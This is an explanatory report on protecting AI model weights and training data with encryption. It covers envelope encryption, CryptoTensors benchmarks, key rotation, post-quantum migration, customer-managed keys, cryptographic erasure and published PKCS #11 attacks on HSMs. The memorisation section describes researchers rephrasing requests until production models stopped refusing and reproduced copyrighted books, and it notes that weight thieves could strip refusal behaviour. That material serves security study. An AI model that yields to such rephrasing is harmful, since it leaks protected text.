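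The simplest way to avoid reusing a nonce with the same key is to create a new data key for every checkpoint and use the chunk number as the nonce. The main danger is a crash, because a program that restarts with the same data key and an old counter may encrypt new weights with a nonce it has already used. After a restart, the program should either resend the identical encrypted chunk or begin again with a new data key.

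Random nonces don't need a counter, but they carry a small risk of collision. For n random 96-bit nonces, the probability that any two match is about n² ÷ 2^97. NIST's specification for AES-GCM, SP 800-38D, limits random nonces to 2^32 encryptions per key, which keeps this probability at about one in 8.6 billion. For the 29,803 chunks in the example, the probability is about one in 1.8 × 10^20. A developer would have to encrypt roughly 144,000 such checkpoints under the same data key to reach NIST's limit.

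The limit also applies to a wrapping key if the HSM wraps data keys with AES-GCM and random nonces. A developer with a few thousand checkpoints won't come close to it, but a service that wraps a separate key for each of several billion user records could.

### Binding chunks to a model and version

A valid tag shows that a chunk is unaltered, but not that it is in the right place. An attacker with write access to storage could swap two chunks, remove the last hundred, or insert a chunk from another checkpoint encrypted with the same data key.

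To prevent this, the developer can put the model's name, its version, the chunk's number and the total number of chunks in the unencrypted label that the tag covers. The server builds the label it expects, such as "version 8, chunk 5 of 29,803", rather than copying one from the file. If chunk 9 is in that position, the tag check fails. Including the total prevents an attacker from shortening the file undetected.

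Labels alone don't stop an attacker from replacing all of version 8 with an old copy of version 7, including its wrapped data key. The old copy is internally consistent, so the server can detect the swap only if it can check which version it should be loading. A signed release record could specify the version, as long as the attacker can't replace that record with an old one too. Such replays matter because an earlier version may have weaker safeguards or a flaw that the developer has since corrected.

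A KMS can check the version before it releases the data key. Amazon's KMS accepts a label, called an encryption context, when it wraps a key, and it unwraps the key only if the caller supplies the same label. If the label contains the version number, a server that requests version 8 but presents version 7's wrapped key gets an error. The label also appears in the audit log, and an access policy can use it to refuse old versions.

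With symmetric encryption, every inference server that can decrypt a checkpoint has the data key, so an intruder on one of them could also encrypt altered weights with valid tags and labels. A digital signature solves this problem because only the training system needs the signing key. The signature should cover a cryptographic hash of every chunk. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for the example total less than a megabyte.

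### What CryptoTensors built and measured

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds envelope encryption and signatures to Safetensors, a widely used file format from Hugging Face. A Safetensors file begins with a readable header that lists each tensor (a block of weights, such as a matrix), its shape and its position, so a program can load one tensor without reading the others. CryptoTensors keeps this ability by encrypting each tensor separately and leaving the header readable. It stores the nonces, tags and wrapped keys in the header, so each encrypted tensor takes up the same space as the original.

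Each tensor has its own data key, and a single master key wraps all the data keys. When a program opens the file, it verifies the header's signature and checks any local conditions set by the file's creator, such as which device may load the model. It then requests the master key, often from a key broker, a service that makes its own checks before sending the key to the program. The program unwraps the data keys itself and decrypts tensors as it needs them.

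Giving the program the master key requires only one request per file, but a KMS normally wouldn't release that key. Anyone who copies it from the program's memory can decrypt every file that uses it. If an HSM kept the master key and unwrapped the data keys instead, loading the largest model in the tests would take 707 calls, one for each tensor.

Zhu and colleagues assume the attacker has the encrypted file but no keys. They also assume the broker is trustworthy, and leave its protection and key distribution out of scope. Their results therefore don't cover an attacker who compromises the broker, gets it to release a key, or reads the memory of an authorised server.

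The header specifies where to find the key that verifies the signature, so a program that trusted any location could accept a forged file signed with the forger's own key. Programs therefore need their own list of trusted signing keys. Another problem is that the signature covers each tensor's AES-GCM tag. An authorised user who knows the data key could change a tensor and then adjust 16 other bytes to produce the same tag, which would leave the signature valid. Signing a hash instead of the tag would prevent this.

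The tests used six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on a server with 512 GB of memory. The table shows the loading times for three of them in Transformers and vLLM, two common programs for running language models.

| Model | Transformers, unencrypted | Transformers, encrypted | vLLM, unencrypted | vLLM, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 s | 2.7 s | 0.3 s | 2.1 s |
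| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 s | 25.6 s | 1.7 s | 27.1 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2 s | 107.7 s | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |

Across all six models, encryption made loading 2 to 6 times slower in Transformers and 6 to 20 times slower in vLLM. It had little effect on speed after loading. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model produced 42.93 tokens per second in vLLM when loaded from an encrypted file and 43.09 when loaded from an ordinary one. Encryption added only 178 KB to that model's file.

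Most of the delay came from moving data in memory. When Zhu and colleagues timed the loading of one 300 MiB tensor, decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds. Copying the encrypted data took 0.185 seconds, and converting the result for use in Python took 0.168. Decrypting two terabytes on one machine would take about six minutes at the measured decryption speed, but loading them would take almost an hour at the overall speed of the encrypted vLLM test. A better implementation could probably eliminate much of the extra time, and a large model would normally load on several machines in parallel.

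The slowdown may also be smaller in practice than in this test. The test server's single hard disk could not have supplied the 32-billion-parameter model in 7.6 seconds, so the operating system had probably kept a copy in memory from an earlier run. A server that downloads weights over a network takes longer to load them even without encryption, so decryption would add proportionally less time.

CryptoTensors can also encrypt only some of a model's tensors. Encrypting a random 10 per cent increased the time to save a model by about 5 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers could encrypt just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts, which may suit a small private addition to a public model. Partial encryption is a poor choice for a model trained from scratch, because a thief would get most of the weights and might retrain the rest. The experiment measured time and memory use but did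 not test whether a thief could repair the model. Even full encryption leaves the names and shapes of the tensors readable, which reveals much of the architecture.

### Changing keys after a leak

Organisations replace keys regularly to limit how much a single leaked key exposes. With envelope encryption, they can do this in several ways that offer very different protection.

Rotating a wrapping key creates a new version for future data keys, and the HSM normally keeps the old version to unwrap existing data keys. Amazon's automatic rotation works this way and leaves the stored data keys and files unchanged. A developer can also rewrap the existing data keys by having the HSM unwrap each one and encrypt it under the new version. For 500 checkpoints, this takes a few hundred small requests and probably finishes in seconds.

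Re-encryption replaces the data key itself. A server has to read the whole file, decrypt it, encrypt it under a new data key and write it back. For 500 checkpoints of two terabytes each, that means processing a petabyte, which would take more than two days at five gigabytes per second. The developer must then delete every copy that uses the old key, including those in backups.

After a data key leaks, only re-encrypting the weights with a new data key helps. Rewrapping encrypts the old 32-byte key under a different wrapping key, and the attacker already has the old key.

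| What the attacker has | What the developer should do | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The wrapping key, but no wrapped data keys | Create a new wrapping key, rewrap the data keys and delete the old wrapped copies | Any old wrapped copy that the developer misses |
| The wrapping key and some wrapped data keys | Create a new wrapping key and re-encrypt the affected files | Encrypted files that the attacker has already copied |
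| A data key, but not the encrypted file | Re-encrypt the file and delete the old copies | Any old copy that the developer misses |
| A data key and the encrypted file | Nothing will protect that copy | The whole file |

Developers often can't tell which row applies, because copying an encrypted file from storage may leave little trace. They are safer assuming that an attacker who had a login to the storage service took everything that login could read.

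NIST's general key-management guideline, SP 800-57 Part 1 (Revision 5, 2020), suggests using a symmetric data key or wrapping key to encrypt for no more than two years, and to decrypt for at most three years after that. A data key that encrypts one checkpoint in a few minutes easily meets the encryption limit, but backups that must last a decade would exceed the decryption limit. NIST allows organisations to adjust these periods to suit their risks, but a developer who keeps encrypted files for longer should have a reason for not re-encrypting them.

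### Recorded connections and quantum computers

The wrapping and data keys described so far are AES keys, but the connection that carries a data key from the HSM to a server usually uses public-key cryptography, either RSA or elliptic curves, to establish a temporary session key. Some services also use public-key encryption to import keys into an HSM, or to release a data key to a machine that has proved what software it is running.

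AES-256 should withstand even a large quantum computer, because the best general quantum attack would still need about 2^128 steps. But public-key systems such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography depend on mathematical problems that such a computer could solve efficiently. The US National Security Agency warned of this danger when it announced new requirements for classified and military networks (NSA, 2022).

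An attacker can start collecting data before a quantum computer is available. Suppose a spy records the connection on which a KMS sends a data key to an inference server, and also steals the encrypted checkpoint. The spy can't read either one today. If a quantum computer later breaks the public-key exchange, the spy can recover the session key, read the data key and decrypt the checkpoint. NSA and two other US agencies warned about this strategy, often called "harvest now, decrypt later", in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023).

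The danger from future quantum computers depends on how long the data must remain secret. The weights of a leading model lose much of their commercial value within a few years, as competitors catch up. Medical records or dangerous laboratory protocols may be just as sensitive in 20 years, so the case for protecting their keys against quantum attack is stronger.

ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in 2024, is the replacement for elliptic-curve key exchange. Its security relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The problem an attacker must solve can be written as a large set of equations whose unknowns are secret numbers. Ordinary algebra would solve the equations easily if they were exact, but each contains a small random error, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve them with the errors included. ML-KEM uses a structured lattice, meaning that its equations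 follow a repeating pattern, which makes the keys smaller and the calculations faster.

In *Prepping for post-quantum*, Patton and Schwabe (2025) calculated that a key exchange with the middle-sized version, ML-KEM-768, sends 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve method. The extra data is a challenge for websites with many short connections. For 1,000 servers fetching data keys, it adds up to about two megabytes, which is negligible compared with the size of the checkpoint.

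A developer who switches the connection to ML-KEM doesn't have to re-encrypt weights that AES-256 already protects. But the switch doesn't protect traffic that someone has already recorded. If a data key was sent over a recorded connection, it may leak later, so the developer has to re-encrypt the file with a new key and send that key over a protected connection.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published four papers about the mathematics behind ML-KEM and its digital signature companion, ML-DSA. It said unreleased versions of its Claude model had found the potential attacks they describe. One paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems faster than any earlier method, though only at sizes far larger than those in use. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic tried and failed to turn the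 algorithm into a practical attack. It still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, which have a repeating pattern. The other three papers increased its confidence in lattices without that pattern.

Anthropic showed its results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group on 16 November. This panel of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that the new attack would need much more computing power than the best known attacks, which are already impractical. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports the group's estimate that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM.

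The algorithm matters because, for certain structured lattices, the computation it needs grows much more slowly than researchers had expected as the blocks of the pattern get larger. All three versions of ML-KEM use blocks of size 256, and the stronger versions gain security by using more blocks rather than larger ones.

The group expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and says the important question is whether any improvement will make the actual standards easier to break. IT-Administrator also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential methods. Confidence in these algorithms could therefore change within the lifetime of an HSM bought today.

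The cryptographers still recommend continuing the move to ML-KEM. Daniele Micciancio of UC San Diego points out in Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that organisations that stopped would keep relying on older methods such as RSA, which need far fewer quantum resources to break. The group also recommends using the highest security level each application can support, and hybrid schemes that combine methods based on different mathematics. For example, a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve protects the session key unless an attacker can break both.

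### The US warnings of 2 December

Two days after Anthropic's publication, US agencies issued two statements that differed in tone. In its own statement, NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", and told operators of national security systems to speed up their transition immediately. In the joint statement, NSA, the national cyber director's office and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

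The statements are compatible if the agencies expect a serious problem that has not yet arrived. NSA was also addressing a different audience, the operators of classified and military networks. The agencies did not name an affected algorithm in either statement, so outsiders can't judge how serious the discoveries are.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that NSA's accompanying guidance tells operators to remove several encryption methods NSA has not approved, including some that protect websites, software signatures and cryptocurrencies. The guidance does not describe these methods as broken. It accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary measure for systems that can't yet move to the new standards, and leaves the lattice-based standards unchanged.

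The warning may not have been related to Anthropic's papers. Matishak and Martin found the connection unclear, and an unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that NSA was referring to a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal", WPXI reported. Cloudflare sells security services, and Prince gave no details that others could check.

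Rumours that an AI laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA, a common key size, have not proved true. The largest related result in the news involved a much smaller key. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that an Anthropic engineer used Claude in September to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips.

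None of this is a reason to stop encrypting weights with AES-256. NSA told operators to prioritize CNSA 2.0, its approved set of algorithms, which includes AES-256. The methods NSA wants to remove appear to be mainly public-key ones, though the undisclosed discoveries make it impossible to be sure. The priority for an AI developer is therefore to find every connection, backup procedure and key import that still depends only on RSA or elliptic curves.

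### Post-quantum support in HSMs

Some of these changes need only new software. Since 2025, Amazon's KMS has supported connections that combine ML-KEM with elliptic-curve key exchange, so a customer can protect data keys in transit by updating the program that calls KMS. Version 3.2 of PKCS #11 adds commands for ML-KEM, and manufacturers including Thales and Entrust have released firmware with the new algorithms for their current HSMs.

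Other parts of an HSM are harder to change. The small program in permanent memory that checks firmware signatures may support only RSA or elliptic curves. An attacker with a quantum computer could then forge the manufacturer's signature and install firmware that exports keys, even if every stored key is an AES key. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that NSA recommends prioritizing quantum-resistant firmware signatures, because they may be difficult or impossible to add after purchase. NSA also advises operators to plan for replacement hardware and to buy devices with enough memory and processing power for future algorithms.

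Official deadlines show how long governments expect the move to quantum-resistant algorithms to take. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use these algorithms. A June memo from the White House budget office gives US agencies until the end of 2030 to change key exchange on their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 to change signatures, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The remaining systems have until 2035. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its targets after Anthropic's publication: a plan by 2028, high-priority systems by 2031 and everything else by 2035.

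These deadlines don't bind most private AI developers, but an HSM bought in 2027 could easily still be in service in 2035. A developer choosing one should ask whether it can verify firmware with a post-quantum signature, whether it uses post-quantum key exchange when cloning keys to another device, and whether the manufacturer can replace both methods later. With envelope encryption, changing the wrapping method takes relatively little work because the HSM has to process only the data keys. If researchers found a serious weakness in AES-256 itself, the developer would have to re-encrypt every checkpoint.

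## Keys for training data: separation, customer control and deletion

An AI developer may have only a few valuable models, but it has many datasets, each with its own permissions. Some users let the developer train on their conversations and others refuse. A business customer may allow its files to train only its own version of a model, and a publisher's licence may expire. European data-protection law lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, and generally gives the organisation a month to respond. If one key encrypted everything, any job that could read one dataset could read them all, and the developer couldn't delete one dataset by destroying the key without losing the rest.

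A server loads a checkpoint's weights in one burst, while a training run reads its data more slowly, over weeks or months. For example, a 90-day run on 15 trillion tokens, stored at four bytes each, would read 60 terabytes at an average of about 8 megabytes per second. A laptop could decrypt data at that rate, but the training machines would need access to the keys for all 90 days.

This slow pace makes it practical to use many data keys. If the developer splits the dataset into 60,000 files of one gigabyte, each with its own key, and the run reads each file once, the KMS unwraps about one key every two minutes. An intruder who wanted the whole dataset within an hour would have to make 60,000 requests instead of the usual 28, which a rate limit or an alarm could catch.

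### Separate keys for three datasets

Imagine a developer that holds users' conversations, files that a business customer has uploaded to fine-tune a model, and a collection of hazardous biology text. One reasonable scheme would look like this:

| Dataset | Wrapping key | Who may start a job | What the job may do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User conversations | In the developer's HSM, with one data key per user | The data team | Filter the conversations of users who agreed to training | 24 hours |
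| Customer's fine-tuning files | In the customer's own KMS | The customer | Fine-tune a model in that customer's project | Until the customer withdraws permission |
| Hazardous biology text | In a separate partition of the HSM | The biosecurity team, after two people approve | Train safety filters and test models for dangerous knowledge | 8 hours |

The KMS identifies each job by its workload identity, a short-lived credential that the platform issues to a running program in place of a stored password. When the filtering job presents a wrapped key from the biology collection, the KMS refuses to unwrap it, even though the same developer owns both datasets.

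The time limit only stops a job from unwrapping more keys, so the developer should also shut down the machine or clear its memory when the job ends. The scheme also depends on who can change a job's code. A researcher who can add a line to the filtering program can make it copy the conversations elsewhere, and the KMS would still identify it as an approved job. A second person therefore needs to review the code before the platform gives it an identity.

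### One training job and the copies it makes

Suppose the developer wants to train a model on the conversations from March. The filtering job first sends the KMS a request for the data keys of the users who agreed to this use. It removes names, phone numbers and passwords, then runs a classifier that discards text about dangerous biology. The developer trained that classifier earlier on the hazardous text, so the filtering job doesn't need the biology key.

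The job writes the remaining text to a new dataset, called a snapshot, encrypted under a new key. A second job tokenises the snapshot, converting its text into the numbers that the model takes as input. Tokenising doesn't keep the text secret, because anyone with the tokeniser can reverse it. The second job also shuffles conversations from many users into shared files. From this point, deleting one user's data key has no effect on that user's text in the snapshot.

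The training machines keep some of these files on local disks to avoid fetching them twice. If a badly formed record crashes the program, the error log may include the record's text. Engineers also save samples to check that the filter works.

| Copy | Key | When the developer deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | One data key per user | When the user asks, or after the normal storage period |
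| Filtered snapshot and tokenised files | One data key per file, under a wrapping key for this snapshot | 30 days after the run |
| Cache on local disks | A temporary key that exists only in the machine's memory | When the machine restarts |
| Error logs and samples | A separate key for the team running the job | After seven days |
| Model checkpoints | The model's own key | When the developer retires the model |

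If a user asks for deletion during a 90-day run, the developer can't wait for the snapshot to expire. It needs an index of which files contain each user's text, so that it can rewrite the affected files. Rewriting a one-gigabyte file takes seconds. Without the index, the developer would have to search or rebuild the whole snapshot.

Copies that people make by hand are the most likely to fall outside this scheme. If an engineer downloads a sample to a laptop to investigate a fault, that sample has no link to the snapshot's key and won't appear in the index.

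### The 2025 guidance on encrypting and signing data

The main government advice on this subject is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and cyber agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

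The agencies advise organisations to encrypt data at rest, in transit and during processing, and describe AES-256 as the de facto industry standard. For storage, they recommend certified devices that comply with FIPS 140-3. They say level 3 provides robust protection, but leave each organisation to choose a level based on its own risk assessment. Their definition of level 3 comes from FIPS 140-2, whose transition period has since ended.

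NSA and its partners pay as much attention to tampering as to theft, because an attacker who can alter training data can alter how the model behaves. As with weights, encryption alone doesn't prevent this. They recommend that organisations:

- sign the original dataset, and have each person who revises it sign the new version;
- use quantum-resistant signatures;
- compute cryptographic hashes to detect changes in storage or transit;
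- record changes in a signed ledger that nobody can edit afterwards.

In the March example, the filtering job would sign its snapshot, and the tokenising job would check that signature before starting. The signature would show that nobody had changed the snapshot since the filter produced it. It wouldn't show that the conversations were accurate or harmless, so the agencies also want organisations to check third-party data for malicious material before accepting it.

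The ten general practices in the guidance contain very little about key custody. The closest is to classify data by sensitivity and match encryption and access controls to each class. A developer could follow all ten and still protect every dataset with one wrapping key.

### Keys that customers control

In the scheme above, the customer's fine-tuning files can't be decrypted without a wrapping key in the customer's own KMS. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this form of envelope encryption for data they store for businesses. The customer can cut off access by changing the permissions on its key.

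OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* (enterprise key management) says that OpenAI keeps the unwrapped data keys in memory and checks with the customer's KMS about once an hour. This makes the service faster and keeps it running through a short KMS outage. But OpenAI can also keep reading the data for up to an hour after the customer revokes the key. The customer's log also doesn't show how often OpenAI reads a conversation, because the KMS records only requests to unwrap a data key.

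The two companies' services compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Where the customer can keep the key | Amazon, Google or Microsoft; Oracle for API projects only | Amazon, Google or Microsoft |
| What one key can cover | A ChatGPT Enterprise workspace or an API project | A Claude Platform workspace or a whole Claude Enterprise organisation |
| Delay after the customer revokes or disables the key | Usually within an hour | About an hour |
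| Moving to a different key | Requires a new workspace or project to keep all data readable | Requires a new workspace on Claude Platform |

According to OpenAI, revoking a key causes ChatGPT Enterprise users to lose their earlier conversations and custom versions of ChatGPT, and API customers to lose stored responses, batch files and fine-tuned models. Rotating a key does not cause these losses, but customers can confuse the two. For example, a customer who means to rotate a key may instead point its alias at a different key. OpenAI treats that as a revocation, and the old data becomes unreadable.

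Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* says that a customer's key protects only data written after the key takes effect. A company that turned on the feature after a year of use would still have that year's conversations under Anthropic's own keys. In June 2026, Anthropic also listed caches, data it keeps for less than 24 hours, audit logs and the Workbench (a tool for testing prompts) as not covered by the customer's key, though backups were covered.

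OpenAI's exclusions are harder to determine. The customer's key applies to what OpenAI calls application state, the data a feature stores in order to work. OpenAI treats abuse-monitoring logs as a separate category. These logs may contain prompts and responses, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. A customer who needs the logs under its own key should ask OpenAI to confirm in writing whether the key covers them. The key doesn't work with the Assistants interface or with fine-tuning on images, but in those cases the customer gets an error message.

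Anthropic is developing a different arrangement for monitoring logs, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Wells Fargo, a US bank that helped shape it, says in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that its logs stay in an environment the bank manages, under the bank's keys, while Anthropic runs the misuse detection. Customers have to opt in to the storage and the keys separately, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, so a customer could keep logs in its own environment without using its own keys.

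Customers who buy AI models through a cloud provider may have a similar choice. Microsoft manages the keys for its Azure OpenAI service by default, but Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest* describes an option for customers to use their own keys, which they can rotate, disable or revoke. Anthropic's services on Amazon's and Google's clouds use those companies' key management services.

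Anthropic uses the same Amazon identity for many customers, so it could in principle apply one customer's key to another customer's request by mistake. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* gives an example key policy that guards against this by letting Anthropic encrypt and decrypt only when the request carries that customer's organisation number as its encryption context. The customer can also restrict the key to particular workspaces. Anthropic tells customers never to copy its identity from an email or chat message, because a forged identity could let an attacker use the key.

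None of this hides the data from the AI developer during normal use, because the developer has the plaintext data keys in memory and has to read the conversation to answer it. A customer-managed key is most useful at the end of a contract or after a breach, when the customer wants to stop the developer from reading stored data. A customer who wants the developer to keep no data needs a zero-retention agreement instead, and on Claude Platform a workspace with its own key can't have one.

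### Deleting data by destroying its key

Deleting a large dataset file by file is slow, and copies on failed disks or old backup tapes may be inaccessible. Cryptographic erasure avoids both problems by destroying the key and leaving the encrypted files where they are. NIST covers the method in SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. The current version, Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced one from 2014.

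The method works only under these conditions:

- The organisation encrypted every copy of the data before storing it.
- It has destroyed every copy of the key, including backups, clones in other HSMs and data keys in memory.
- No plaintext remains in caches, logs, exports or anyone's personal files.

The customer-managed keys described above often fail the first condition because the older data was never encrypted with the customer's key, so destroying the key leaves that data readable.

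To meet the second condition, the organisation can destroy either the data key or the wrapping key above it. NIST (2025) says the revision widens the types of key that can be used for erasure and bases their destruction on the zeroisation rules of ISO/IEC 19790, the standard behind FIPS 140-3. The revision also clarifies when keys managed by someone else may be acceptable. This matters for cloud customers, who can't watch the provider wipe its HSMs and have to rely on its statements and certificates.

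Disabling a key doesn't erase anything, since an administrator can enable it again. Deleting a key may also take time. Amazon's KMS waits 7 to 30 days before destroying a key so that customers can cancel a mistaken deletion, and until then someone with the right permissions could still recover the data.

This delay matters when a developer has to delete one person's data by a deadline. Suppose the developer has 100 million users with one data key each. At 60 bytes per wrapped key, the table of keys is only 6 GB. When a user asks for deletion on 3 April, the developer removes that user's wrapped key from the table. But an old backup of the table still contains the wrapped key, and the wrapping key can still unwrap it.

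To make the backup useless, the developer creates a new wrapping key, rewraps the remaining users' keys with it and destroys the old one. At 10,000 requests per second, rewrapping takes just under three hours. If the developer does this on the first day of each month and then waits Amazon's minimum of seven days, the user's data becomes unrecoverable on 8 May, 35 days after the request. To finish within a month, the developer would need to change the wrapping key more often, perhaps every two weeks.

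Courts can also require developers to keep data. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. A developer that automatically destroys keys needs a way to keep the keys for records a court has named while still destroying the rest.

### What a model keeps after the data are gone

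Destroying a dataset's key has no effect on a model already trained on that dataset. Training sometimes stores passages in the weights precisely enough for the model to repeat them, which researchers call memorisation.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this on four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the model refused, they tried many slightly altered versions of the request until one worked. They then repeatedly asked for more and measured how much of the book the model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages.

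Researchers recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3. They recovered only 4 per cent from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. The settings differed between models, so these figures are not a fair ranking. GPT-4.1's low figure also doesn't show that its weights contain little of the book, because the refusal cut the test short. Someone who stole the weights could try to remove the refusal behaviour.

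A famous book is an extreme case, because many copies and quotations of it appear online. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that models memorise more as they get larger and as a passage appears more often in the training data. A model is therefore much less likely to reproduce word for word a private conversation that appears once, but the risk isn't zero. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 unique passages of training data, some containing people's contact details.

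Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates and personal details before training. Once a model has memorised data, the most reliable remedy is to return to a checkpoint saved before it was trained on that data and retrain without it. That may be practical for a small fine-tuned model, but for a leading model it could mean repeating months of work. Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the facial-recognition models it had built with its users' photos.

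Fine-tuning for a single customer is easier to undo. If the customer's key also protects the fine-tuned model, as it does at OpenAI, revoking the key makes both the model and its training files unusable. For models trained on many people's data, the developer needs a record of which datasets went into each checkpoint to know which models to retrain after it destroys a key.

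## Formal analyses and laboratory attacks on HSMs

Destroying a key deletes data only if nobody has copied the key, and a wrapping key protects checkpoints only while it stays inside its HSM. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to get keys out of HSMs, security chips and USB tokens. Some looked for permitted commands that reveal a key when combined. Others attacked the firmware, the way a chip generates or uses its keys, or the case around it.

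### When one key can both wrap and decrypt

In PKCS #11, the C_WrapKey command encrypts one key under another so that it can leave the device safely. The C_Decrypt command decrypts ordinary data and returns the plaintext. Clulow (2003), in *On the Security of PKCS #11*, showed that these two commands can reveal a protected key if a single key has permission for both:

1. The attacker takes over a program that has logged in, and finds or creates a key K that may both wrap keys and decrypt data.
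2. The device wraps the target key T under K and returns the encrypted copy.
3. The attacker sends this copy back for decryption under K, as if it were ordinary data.
4. The device returns T in plaintext.

Every step is a legitimate command, and nothing about an encrypted key distinguishes it from other encrypted data.

Clulow pointed out that this attack works only on keys that may leave the device in encrypted form. A wrapping key marked unextractable is therefore safe from it, but can still put other keys at risk. When a server loads a checkpoint, the HSM decrypts the data key with C_Decrypt, so the wrapping key needs permission to decrypt. If an administrator also gives it permission to wrap, a program that only needs to load checkpoints could read every extractable key on the same token.

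Some of Clulow's other attacks also threaten unextractable keys. One uses a command that combines a key with a known pattern to make a related key. An attacker who makes 2^16 related keys needs to find only one of them to work out the original. For DES, an older cipher with 56-bit keys, this cuts the average search from 2^55 guesses to 2^39, which a $1,000 circuit board of the time could complete in 22 hours. For AES-256, the search would fall from 2^255 guesses to 2^239, which is still far too many to try.

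Long keys are more vulnerable to a command that makes a short key from part of a longer one. If a device allowed 8-bit pieces, an attacker could guess a 256-bit key piece by piece in at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 attempts. Clulow thought the unextractable setting defended against this misuse, but doubted that the command belonged in the standard. Manufacturers don't always disable risky commands. Bedrune and Campana (2019), in *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!*, cite a 2015 report of a key-extraction flaw in SafeNet HSMs, which enabled a weak PKCS #11 mechanism by default.

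### Testing commercial tokens with a model checker

PKCS #11 has about 70 functions, so nobody can check every sequence of commands by hand. Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues built Tookan to automate the search (*Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens*, 2010). Tookan sends commands to a real token to determine which functions and key settings it allows, then builds a simplified model in which each command is a rule. For example, one rule lets an attacker who can use a wrapping key and an extractable key obtain the extractable key encrypted under the wrapping key.

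A program called a model checker applies these rules in different orders, looking for a sequence that reveals a sensitive key to the attacker. If it finds one, Tookan runs the corresponding commands on the token to check that they produce the key, which rules out false alarms.

Bortolozzo and colleagues tested 17 commercial tokens and found attacks on nine. The other eight had severely restricted functions. Secgroup, the Venice research group behind Tookan, later listed results for 18 devices, ten of them vulnerable. On six of those ten, the first flaw Tookan found was that the token returned a sensitive key's value on request, so no combination of commands was needed. Every device that could wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable to some attack.

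The devices tested were USB tokens and smart cards, not the HSMs that large organisations put in data centres. The closest product to those was a software simulator of an Eracom HSM, which was vulnerable to the wrap-and-decrypt attack. The results show that manufacturers often implemented the standard badly, but we can't use them to estimate what share of HSMs had the same faults.

Refusing to create a key that can both wrap and decrypt is a partial repair. An attacker can reach the same result by other routes, each of which needs its own restriction:

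| Route | Restriction that blocks it |
|---|---|
| Create a key that can wrap and decrypt at the same time | Conflicting attributes: the device rejects the combination |
| Wrap the target with a key, then change that key's permission from wrapping to decrypting | Sticky attributes: nobody can reverse certain settings |
| Import one encrypted key twice, once for wrapping and once for decrypting | Wrapping format: the encrypted key carries its permissions, and the device checks them on import |

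The group added these restrictions to openCryptoki, an open-source software token, and secgroup's *CryptokiX* describes the modified version. In secgroup's tests, the original token was vulnerable to all three attacks. Each restriction blocked only one of them, so the token resisted all three attacks only with all three restrictions switched on.

Bortolozzo and colleagues also proposed secure templates, which limit the combinations of permissions a key can have when someone generates or imports it. They need no new cryptography, so they suit existing devices. But a small extension can undo their protection. Later analysis found that Caml Crush, a software filter for PKCS #11 that used secure templates, was insecure because it also let users compute authentication codes.

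Changing the standard so that wrapped keys always carry their permissions would be a more lasting repair. The 2016 OASIS proposal *PKCS11 wrapping with templates v2* describes how a device could refuse to import a sensitive key as a non-sensitive one. Meanwhile, developers can make long-lived keys unextractable from the start, give each key a single purpose and disable commands they don't use.

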